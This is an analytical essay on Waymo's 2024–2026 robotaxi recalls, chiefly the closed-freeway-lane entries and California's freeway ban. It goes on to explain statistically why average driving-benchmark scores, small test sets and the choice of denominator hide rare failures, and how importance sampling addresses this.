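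A vehicle normally moves in the direction it faces, so its angle helps a planner predict where it will go. The towed pickup was not moving in the direction it faced. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) describes the fault as a potentially inaccurate prediction of the towed vehicle's movement. Waymo corrected the software and had updated the whole fleet by mid-January 2024, a month before it filed the recall.

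Both vehicles ran the same software, so they made the same mistake when they met the same truck. Shared software probably also explains why several robotaxis entered closed lanes on the same day in 2026.

The next recall, in June 2024, covered 672 vehicles and followed a single crash. An empty Waymo vehicle was pulling over in a Phoenix alley to pick up a passenger when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 13 km/h. The poles in that alley stood at road level, with no kerb in front of them. Waymo found that its software had given the pole a low damage score, which underestimated the harm a collision would cause. The map also lacked the hard edge between the roadway and the poles. Waymo corrected both the score and the map.

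Utility poles are among the most common roadside objects, but few stand where a car might drive, so the layout made the scene rare. The low damage score suggests that the software detected the pole but gave it too little weight.

### Gates and chains

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo on 13 May 2024. The Los Angeles Times reports that the investigation began with 22 incidents, several involving "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". On 23 May, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024.

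Waymo later reported nine more collisions between February and December 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed for the resulting recall of 1,212 vehicles, lists a total of 16. None of the collisions caused an injury.

Waymo attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barrier or how it responded after detection, but does not say how many cases were of each kind. Either is plausible. A chain across a driveway is thin and gives a laser scanner little surface to measure, while a gate may be moving, so the vehicle has to judge whether it will be open in time.

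The fix was a software release that Waymo began installing on 7 November 2024 and had on every vehicle by 26 December. Waymo says the release significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but gives no figure. The last of the 16 collisions was on 11 December, during the rollout. If that vehicle already had the new software, the fix was incomplete, but Waymo does not specify which version it was running.

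Waymo filed the recall in May 2025, more than four months after the last vehicle had received the update, so the filing date does not indicate when the vehicles became safer. According to its report, the company filed to meet its reporting obligations.

### Closed ramps in Phoenix and closed lanes in the Bay Area

Waymo began driving without a safety driver on Phoenix freeways in 2024, first with employees as passengers and later with customers, according to Engadget. It began robotaxi service on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Freeways have no traffic lights, and pedestrians and oncoming cars seldom appear in the vehicle's path. But a vehicle traveling at 30 m/s has little time to interpret a row of cones, and people may be working on foot behind them.

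The first cases of 2026 were in Phoenix, where one robotaxi drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway work zone on 11 April and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo gives these dates in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers its June recall. Road agencies had planned the closures, so a map or route planner with current information could have kept the vehicles away even if their cameras missed the signs.

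Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the entries on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company introduced measures to improve how its vehicles recognised and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes where construction was under way. They were in the lane next to the closure and drove between the cones separating it from the closed lanes.

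Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo from San Mateo to San Francisco when they reached a place where several lanes merged. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Slade recalls construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and says the car then sped up. Police chased it through the work zone before it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

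Slade posted a video on 19 May, so his car was probably one of the seven. He wrote that the car had "blasted through cones", whereas Waymo describes the vehicles as driving between them. SFist (2026) reports that a second video from Slade shows a remote operator taking over before the car reached the work zone. If so, the software may not have been solely responsible. Waymo's recall report does not mention a remote operator in any of the entries.

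Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and soon announced a pause in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. It said it needed time to build what it had recently learned into its software.

### The June recall

On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all of those with the fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo filed its first report with NHTSA on 17 June, before it had finished installing the remedy. In that report, Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operating procedures.

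The amended report of 2 July is more specific. The new software was meant to do the following:

- recognise freeway work zones more reliably;
- give work zones more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards;
- slow down when the vehicle may be in a work zone;
- respond better to emergency vehicles there.

Waymo also improved its procedures for identifying planned work zones, the kind of closure its robotaxis entered in Phoenix. It gave remote staff more ways to assist a vehicle that had already entered one.

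Installation began on 16 June and reached every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Waymo started returning vehicles to freeways on 25 June. The return seems to have been gradual, because *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still reported it as new on 29 July.

### Why a vehicle might choose a closed lane

Waymo's report gives two causes: the system may fail to recognise the work zone, and/or it may put too much weight on avoiding another freeway hazard. Waymo has not published the calculation behind these decisions, but a simplified example shows how either fault can send a vehicle between the cones.

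Suppose a truck starts to merge into the ego vehicle's lane. The planner can brake and stay behind the truck, or move into the empty lane on the other side of the cones. It might choose the closed lane if

p × C < H

where p is the system's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, C is the penalty for driving in a closed lane and H is the penalty for staying near the truck. The numbers here are invented.

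| Situation | p | C | p × C | H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure recognised, high penalty | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 10 | Stay behind the truck |
| Closure not recognised | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 10 | Enter the closed lane |
| Closure recognised, penalty too low | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | Enter the closed lane |

Better recognition of work zones raises the probability p, and giving them higher priority raises the penalty C. Raising C can partly compensate for poor recognition. With a penalty of 50, even a probability of 0.3 gives an expected penalty of 15, which is enough to keep the vehicle out of the work zone.

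But a high penalty also makes the vehicle avoid some open lanes. If the system wrongly assigns a 25% chance of closure to an open lane with cones beside it, the expected penalty is 0.25 × 50 = 12.5, and the vehicle stays next to the truck unnecessarily. Emergency braking involves a similar compromise. Waymo's instruction to slow down when the vehicle may be in a work zone helps by limiting the damage while the system is unsure.

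Entering a closed lane is sometimes the better choice. A human driver might swerve between the cones to avoid a certain crash if no one was working there. Waymo's wording reflects this, since it calls the priority given to other hazards inappropriate in the cases covered by the recall, not wrong in general.

A planner can rate a closed freeway lane as unusually safe because the lane has little or no moving traffic. The cones along it often stand several car lengths apart, so a planner that treats each cone as a separate obstacle can find a clear path between two of them. To avoid the lane, it has to treat the whole row as a boundary.

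Entering a closed freeway lane is almost the reverse of the problem in Fail2Drive, where PlanT 2.0 seemed to react to cones without checking for free space. Part of the closed lane is physically free, and only the meaning of the cones makes it off limits. Simulated tests in which roadworks fill the lane would not reveal this mistake, because the vehicle would have no room to enter. ROADWork4D's strict lane rule comes closer to testing for it, since it penalises a vehicle for entering a closed lane even if it hits nothing.

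### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, eight more robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese article based on coverage by the car site Carscoops, reports that cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles marked these closures. The robotaxis could continue at high speed after entering.

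On 6 November, Waymo changed the conditions under which its vehicles could use freeways, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three robotaxis entered lanes that crews had closed with cones. These dates come from Waymo's second recall report on freeway closures, which Boursorama summarised in *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a French version of a Reuters report.

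The change of 6 November was an operating limit, although Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, calls it a software update. The entries on 9 November therefore show that the limit did not keep vehicles away from every closure, but they do not test a new way of recognising cones.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries | Place | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Phoenix | Freeway restrictions and better handling of closures |
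| 18 May | 7 | Bay Area | Freeway pause, recall and new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Includes US 101 in the Bay Area | Tighter operating limits |
| 9 November | 3 | Not given | Freeway suspension and another recall |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, says that three Waymo vehicles entered a work zone on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. If both dates are right, these vehicles are probably among the eight that Waymo counted up to 6 November, and the three on 9 November are separate. But the two accounts are similar enough that they could describe the same event with different dates.

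### The police traffic break

On 6 November, a Waymo vehicle also tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. This gives crews time to clear debris or a crash farther ahead.

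A video shows the Waymo trying to get round the patrol cars. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Hogan doubts the robotaxi would have hit anything, but points out that it could have reached a stretch of road that workers or police believed to be empty.

In a traffic break, a single patrol car weaves across several lanes but cannot block them all at once. When it moves left, the right-hand lane opens up, and a planner that uses only positions and speeds may treat the gap as a chance to overtake.

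Benchmarks can encourage this mistake. Tuning a planner to score well on interPlan's obstacles or CARLA's slow hazards would reward it for getting past whatever is in its way, but not for staying behind a police car. SemanticPlan tests whether a vehicle follows police instructions, but such tests are still uncommon.

Waymo has not publicly explained the attempt to pass. The attempt may be one of the eight entries up to 6 November, since patrol vehicles marked some of those closures.

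### California's freeway ban

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all California freeways on 11 November and announced the decision on 17 November. It called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the vehicles had repeatedly entered active work zones where people, vehicles and equipment were present. The ban covers rides and driverless testing.

The DMV stressed that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for the entries in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

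Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere on the day the ban took effect (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The suspension also covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Waymo continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its rides on city streets continued.

On 19 November, Waymo filed the closed-lane recall, numbered 26E086, and a separate one over traffic that police direct by hand. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, which *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes as all of Waymo's driverless vehicles. The June recall covered only the fifth-generation system, but these also cover the newer sixth generation, so in Waymo's assessment the closed-lane problem affects both.

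Waymo had applied an interim remedy for closed lanes to its whole fleet by 11 November, but was still working on the permanent one when NHTSA published the report on 24 November. The interim remedy is probably mainly to keep the vehicles off freeways.

The recall over hand-directed traffic followed a collision on 8 May. A Waymo vehicle correctly stopped for a police officer at an intersection, but passing cars blocked its view of the officer. When the way ahead cleared, it moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The system had recognised the instruction but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November.

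In two of Waymo's other recalls, robotaxis similarly detected a hazard and began the correct response but did not complete it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes robotaxis that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus but sometimes moved off before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded away its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, a robotaxi could slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop.

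Waymo's vehicles were still off the freeways on 30 November, when Planetizen published *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Neither the DMV nor Waymo appears to have announced an end to the ban by 4 December.

### Did the June remedy work?

The autumn entries are clear evidence that the June remedy did not completely solve the problem. Waymo must have judged the remaining risk acceptable, because it began returning vehicles to freeways nine days after it started installing the new software. Either its tests included too few closures like those in October and November, or the vehicles still failed some of them and Waymo considered the failures rare enough to accept. The DMV has good reason to ask for evidence that the next fix works before the vehicles return.

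However, the remedy may still have had an effect. Waymo recorded 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but its vehicles could have encountered very different numbers of freeway closures in the two periods. By November, Waymo had more vehicles and offered freeway rides in Austin, which was not among the places where it had paused them in May. If its vehicles encountered twice as many closures in the second period, a similar number of entries would mean that the system had become about twice as reliable at closures.

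The entries are also not independent. At least 12 of the 13 in spring happened on two days, and the five vehicles that drove past closure signs in Phoenix on 19 April may all have met the same closure. If they did, counting every vehicle can make one difficult work zone look like five separate failures. But a fleet that can repeat a mistake several times in a day before the company intervenes has a serious weakness. A warning sent to every vehicle after the first entry might have prevented the rest.

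The causes in autumn may also have been different. Wilkins quotes the November report as describing vehicles "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The quotation includes nothing about giving too much priority to other hazards, so the June update may have fixed that part of the problem. This is weak evidence, because the quotation is brief and a vehicle could fail to avoid a closed lane by giving another hazard too much priority. The June recall also did not apply to the sixth-generation vehicles, which complicates the comparison.

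Waymo's November report counts entries from 1 October, so it is hard to tell how well the vehicles performed between late June and the end of September. The lack of reported entries over the summer could be due to a successful update, a slow return to freeways or simply the starting date of the count. Telling these explanations apart would require Waymo to publish how many closures its vehicles met each month, how many they entered and which software they were running.

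The school-bus recall is a stronger example of a fix that fell short. Waymo released an update in late 2025 to stop its vehicles from passing school buses with flashing lights. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, and most of the violations under examination happened after Waymo reported installing it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

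### Waymo's defence

Waymo says that none of the 11 autumn entries led to a collision or an injury. Its June report does not address collisions or injuries for the 13 spring entries, but InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* states that no one had reported any injuries or deaths. This is evidence that the vehicles can still avoid people and equipment after entering by mistake, but 24 entries are too few to rule out a substantial chance of a serious crash in a future one.

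Waymo also emphasises that it acted voluntarily. It restricted its own freeway driving in April and May, notified state and federal regulators, and halted freeway rides in states where no regulator had told it to. Potter reports that the company called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents". The entries were rare relative to all of Waymo's driving, but four groups of them in seven months are hard to reconcile with that description.

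Waymo also said in May that its vehicles safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. The vehicles must therefore handle the great majority of roadworks safely, and the entries are rare by comparison. But the figure does not separate freeways from city streets, or a closed lane from a few cones on the pavement. Calculating a fair failure rate for the fault in these recalls would require the number of closed freeway lanes the vehicles encountered.

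Waymo's broadest argument is that its vehicles cause less harm than human drivers. In June 2026, the company estimated that its vehicles had 92% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have over the same distance, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. By November, it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, according to Potter.

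There is little independent evidence on the 92% estimate. The closest is an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. That is encouraging because a per-mile rate accounts for the growth of the fleet, and Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. But the analysis compares Waymo with its own past record, not with human drivers, and it covers all crashes, most of which injure no one seriously.

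The insurer Swiss Re has also found that Waymo's vehicles are safer than human drivers. Its results are useful because they draw on insurance claims rather than the crash reports behind Waymo's estimate. However, Swiss Re did the research with Waymo, so the findings are only partly independent.

Raw crash counts are weak evidence against the estimate. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of California's 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes by 19 November 2026. But Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the state, and the count includes minor crashes and crashes that other drivers caused. Without the distance each company drove, we cannot tell whether Waymo's vehicles crash more often than others.

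In CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, argues that self-driving cars should meet a higher standard than human drivers. By that standard, beating the human average would not by itself justify a fault that the company could correct. His argument is compatible with the estimate, which then stood at 91%.

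The 92% figure is also weak evidence about safety in freeway work zones. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, and in California it had done so for less than a year when it published the estimate, so most of the driving the estimate covers was probably on city streets. The estimate also counts only crashes that cause serious injuries, so it excludes cases where a robotaxi passes within a metre of a road worker at 100 km/h, which is the kind of danger the DMV cited when it imposed the ban.

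## Why average scores hide these failures

Waymo's estimate of 92% fewer serious crashes could be accurate even though its robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes 24 times in 2026. An average over all driving weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a system can fail badly in a rare situation with little effect on its average.

### The average as a mixture

The average score on a test is

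average = (1 − p) × C + p × R

where p is the share of rare events in the test, C is the average score in common situations and R is the average score in rare ones. Long-tail situations made up about 0.03% of the distance in Waymo's logs, so p = 0.0003. A planner that scores 90 in both kinds of situation has an average of 90. If its rare-case score falls to 0, the average becomes

0.9997 × 90 + 0.0003 × 0 = 89.973

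The planner now fails at every rare event, but its average score has dropped by only 0.027 points. Scores on Bench2Drive usually vary by one or two points between runs of the same planner, enough to hide a drop dozens of times as large.

Averaging also affects which version of a planner developers keep. Suppose version A scores 90.03 in common situations and 0 in rare ones, while version B scores 90 in both. Version A has the higher average, 90.003, because it brakes slightly more smoothly. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) similarly warns that progress in average scenes may not reduce rare, dangerous failures, and that planners can match or exceed human scores while those failures go undetected.

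### How the test mix decides the headline

Benchmarks differ in their share of rare events, and that share can reverse the ranking of two planners. PDM-Closed scores 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenes and 42 on interPlan. The table shows weighted averages of these two scores for different proportions of each benchmark, alongside those of an invented planner that scores 88 on nuPlan and 64 on interPlan. These averages don't account for differences between the two scoring formulas.

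| Share of rare scenes | PDM-Closed | Invented planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 92.0 | 88.0 |
| 10% | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| 50% | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| 100% | 42.0 | 64.0 |

The invented planner ranks first once rare scenes make up more than about 15% of the test. Neither ranking is wrong, but a reader who sees only the headline score cannot tell what share of the scenes were rare.

A similar reversal happened in the CARLA comparison by Atasever and colleagues. TF++ ranked fourth on whole routes, scoring 53.6, but first on single-event segments, scoring 55.9. CaRL's score fell from 74.4 on routes to 42.8 on segments. The segments are also shorter than the routes, so the mix of events may not explain the whole change.

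The 53.6 for TF++ is an average of four very different results: 90.2, 66.4, 55.3 and 2.5. The 2.5 comes from Longest6, where TF++ completed only 4.6% of the distance on average. Stopping that early may indicate a fault in the set-up. Without Longest6, TF++ would average 70.6.

Adding difficult events does not always lower a score. In *HiDrive*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 330 short CARLA routes with unusual obstacles and difficult decisions, and divided them into Basic, Hard and Thorny sets. KnowVal, the best of the ten models they tested, scored 46.6 overall, with 42.6 on the Basic set, 56.8 on Hard and 47.9 on Thorny. It would have scored higher overall on a test with fewer Basic routes.

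The penalties help explain this, because a model can fail what a Hard route tests and still score well on it. For example, a Hard route may test whether the vehicle slows down for pedestrians beside a puddle. A vehicle that splashes them and drives on loses 20% of its score, so it can still get 80. On a Basic route with roadworks, hitting a static object normally reduces the score by 35%, and the vehicle may also get stuck.

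### Choosing the wrong denominator

A failure rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity to fail. Waymo recorded 13 entries into closed freeway lanes over 38 days in spring 2026, and said that its vehicles safely passed more than 10,000 construction zones a day. Dividing one by the other gives

13 / (38 × 10,000) ≈ 1 in 29,000

The relevant denominator, however, is the number of freeway closures that the vehicles met, which Waymo has not published. If only 500 of the 380,000 passes had been freeway closures, a purely hypothetical number, the rate would be

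13 / 500 ≈ 1 in 38

With 5,000 closures, also a hypothetical figure, the rate per closure would be about 1 in 385. A road crew working behind the cones needs this rate because it describes what an approaching robotaxi is likely to do.

Dividing failures by all work zones can also make a system appear to improve when it has not. If Waymo doubled its city service and its vehicles met twice as many work zones there, the failure rate per work zone would fall by almost half, even if the vehicles behaved the same as before at freeway closures.

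### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a planner passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of this clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a planner passes all n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. It works well for large n and is slightly too high for small n. interPlan's original set has ten scenes per type, for which the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%. A planner that passes all ten construction zones could still fail at about one in four. With Bench2Drive's five routes per event type, the exact bound is 45%.

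Even these bounds assume that the trials are a random sample of the situations of interest, and trials with hand-placed cones are not. On real roads, Waymo's vehicles would have to encounter about 3,000 freeway closures in a row without entering any to show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000.

The best-known use of this reasoning concerns road deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

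3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because the fleet would have to record about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before vehicles go on sale. Testing for less serious events takes much less driving. The rate for reported crashes was 190 per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to demonstrate a rate no higher than that.

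Larger fleets have weakened part of the argument. On RAND's assumptions, the 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's November recalls would cover 275 million miles in just over 100 days. Real robotaxis would take longer because they have to charge and wait for passengers, but that distance is now feasible. The 8.8 billion miles would still take about nine years, and by then Waymo would have changed the software many times.

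*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula for driving with no failures. Kalra and Paddock also limit the normal approximation to cases with more than 30 failures, and the 96 deaths are well above that.

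### Results by type, tail averages and paired tests

The simplest remedy is to publish a result for each type of event, as Atasever and colleagues did, but each result then rests on fewer trials. Suppose a planner fails 10% of the time at every type of event. With five routes per type, it would fail two or more routes in about 8% of types by chance. Across Bench2Drive's 44 types, that would create three or four apparent weaknesses. Testing 100 routes per type would give much more reliable results, but would require 4,400 runs instead of 220.

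A score for a single type can still be misleading. Bulat and colleagues point out that it combines whether the vehicle attempts the manoeuvre with whether it completes the manoeuvre without contact. In some of their tests, the driving score could rank a model that never stops above models that stop correctly. They measure attempts and contact-free passes separately in tests such as the narrowing gap between parked cars, and report the point at which each rate crosses 50%, which requires repeated runs at every step.

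A tail average uses only the worst scores, such as the lowest 5%. If a planner scores 92 in 980 scenes and 0 in 20, its ordinary average is 90.2. The worst 5% consists of those 20 failures and 30 scenes at 92, so the tail average is 55.2. Raising the 20 failures to 92 would add less than two points to the ordinary average and almost 37 to the tail average. The single worst score would be stricter still, but it would be 0 whether a planner failed in one scene or 500.

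The lowest scores may also come from faults in the test, as many of PDM-Closed's did in ordinary nuPlan scenes. Averaging only the lowest scores can't make up for a test that contains very few rare events. If these events make up 0.03% of the scenes, they make up at most 0.6% of the worst 5%.

Paired tests change one thing in a scene and keep the rest the same, as Fail2Drive does with its routes. They need fewer trials than tests on unrelated scenes because the difficulty of the road affects both versions equally. For example, a planner might fail on 30 of 100 original scenes and 40 of 100 edited ones. If the two sets were unrelated, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could be due to chance. If they were pairs, with 28 failing in both versions, 12 only after the edit and 2 only before it, the margin would be about 7 points.

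*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) compares how Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner each perform on edited and unedited versions of the same scenarios. It used 100 edited scenarios on each simulation platform, all of which its checks had found avoidable. The planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on the edited versions, and every confidence interval for the increase was above zero. Nearly all the extra failures were at-fault collisions with a vehicle that cut across the planner's path or braked in front of it. This is good evidence that the edits caused the extra failures, but it does not show how often drivers behave like that on real roads.

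### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests rare events much more often than they occur, then corrects for this when calculating the crash rate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) similarly estimates how often a safety measure, such as time to collision, falls below a threshold in standard traffic, rather than trying to prove that a vehicle is always correct.

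The formula is

crash rate ≈ (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / n, with w = P / q

where c is 1 if a test ends in a crash and 0 if it does not, P is the probability of that situation in real driving and q is its probability in the test. The weight w is small for a situation that the test includes too often.

In an invented example, a vehicle meets a closed lane on one drive in 10,000 and crashes at 10% of them. Testers run 1,000 simulated drives, half of them with a closed lane. The weight for a closed lane is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the vehicle crashes in 50 of the 500 closed lanes and never on an ordinary drive, the raw crash rate is 5%, but the weighted rate is

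50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001

or one crash per 100,000 drives. Recording 50 such crashes in ordinary driving would take about 5 million drives.

The estimate depends on accurate weights. If closed lanes were really ten times as common as assumed, crashes at them would be ten times as common too. The example also tests ordinary driving very little. Each ordinary drive has a weight of about 2, so a single crash in one would raise the estimate to about 0.002, roughly 200 times its original value. Testers therefore need to know in advance where most crashes are likely to happen.

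This becomes harder in more complex traffic because the weight multiplies the probabilities of many separate decisions by other drivers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) limits the problem by changing the behaviour of only one critical vehicle near the ego vehicle. The others drive as they would in normal traffic.

### The curse of rarity

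Rare events are hard to learn from as well as to measure. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, define the curse of rarity as the combination of very rare dangerous events and the huge number of variables in a driving scene. As a result, most of the data contains little information about those events. The problem gets worse as systems become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

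A neural network learns in small steps, each based on an average over a batch of examples. If rare events make up 0.03% of the data, about three-quarters of batches of 1,000 examples contain none at all. A batch that does contain one can push the network sharply in a different direction. Liu and Feng show that, under certain assumptions,

variance using all data ≥ (1 / p) × variance using only the rare events

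where the variance measures how much the estimated step changes from batch to batch. For p = 0.0003, the factor is about 3,300, and for one event in a million it is a million. The result assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing useful on average, and that individual examples push the network about equally hard whether they are rare or not. Liu and Feng consider the latter most plausible early in training.

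They also report that common events often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one in safety-critical perception, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one. In a preprint of the article, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that a system must learn not only from crashes but also from near misses, in which it avoided the crash. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) adds that dangerous near misses make estimates of crash risk more precise without requiring more crashes.

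*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to testing. The researchers trained the simulated cars around the ego vehicle to decide when to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses every moment of every drive, the cars failed to learn. The researchers then kept only the moments when a crash was possible soon afterwards. This removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the cars learned to cause crashes.

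For the safety test itself, they trained the cars to make the crash estimate as precise as possible and corrected it with importance sampling. On a simulated 400 m stretch of two-lane highway, the ego vehicle crashed in 0.32% of the stress tests but only 0.000016% of tests in normal traffic. The uncorrected stress tests therefore overstated the crash risk by a factor of about 20,000. After this correction, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the test.

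Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in normal traffic and about 91,000 in the stress environment, or 2,100 times fewer. The stress tests would include more crashes, about 290 compared with about 30, because their crashes have unequal weights and each provides less information. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in normal traffic.

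The method does not yet cover the closed lanes that caused Waymo's recalls. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the movement of other vehicles and the shape of the road, and list temporary changes to the road separately. To include work zones, researchers would need good data on how often crews close lanes and how they arrange the cones. The realism of the crash rate also depends on that of the simulated traffic, although Feng and colleagues modelled the traffic on recorded driving.

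### Why a stress score is not a crash risk

interPlan, Fail2Drive and HiDrive have no weights for converting their scores into a crash rate. The rate depends on both exposure and failure:

crashes per mile = e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …

where e is how often the vehicle meets a situation per mile and f is the probability of a crash each time. Stress tests provide information only about f.

Suppose a planner meets a closed lane every 1,000 miles and crashes 1% of the time. It meets a donkey every 10 million miles and always hits it. Closed lanes then cause one crash per 100,000 miles, 100 times as many as donkeys do. In a stress test with ten scenes of each, the planner would probably pass every closed lane scene and fail every donkey scene. A developer who relied on that result would fix the donkey problem first, even though it is less important.

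Weighting the scenes afterwards may not be possible if they are unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations for unrealistic behaviour, movement and mixes of scenes. It instead uses records of real crashes to guide its simulated traffic.

Averages over real driving are the right measure of total harm if the quantity averaged is harm. This is true of Waymo's comparison of injury crashes, but not of the nuPlan score. A fatal collision lowers the nuPlan score for one scene by at most 100 points, which affects the average no more than losing one point for rough braking in each of 100 scenes.

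Fixing a rare failure can also make common driving worse. Liu and Feng warn that too many false alarms make vehicles overcautious, although they give no measured example. In the example with one closed lane per 10,000 drives, suppose a fix cuts the crash probability at the closed lane from 10% to 1%, which prevents 0.9 crashes per 100,000 drives. If the fix also causes needless hard braking on one drive in 1,000, and one in 100 of those events leads to a rear-end collision, it adds 1 crash per 100,000 drives. The stress score improves from 90% to 99%, but total crashes rise slightly. The fix might still be worthwhile if the crashes it prevents would have killed road workers and the new ones cause only minor damage.

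In SemanticPlan, letting a language model stop the car reduced progress, which lowered the overall score. AutoAgent0 seemed to avoid a similar drawback, since BridgeDrive's results on Fail2Drive's standard routes barely changed, but 100 routes are too few to rule out a small increase in crashes. To show that a fix causes fewer than one extra crash per 100,000 ordinary drives, a developer would need about 300,000 ordinary drives without a crash.
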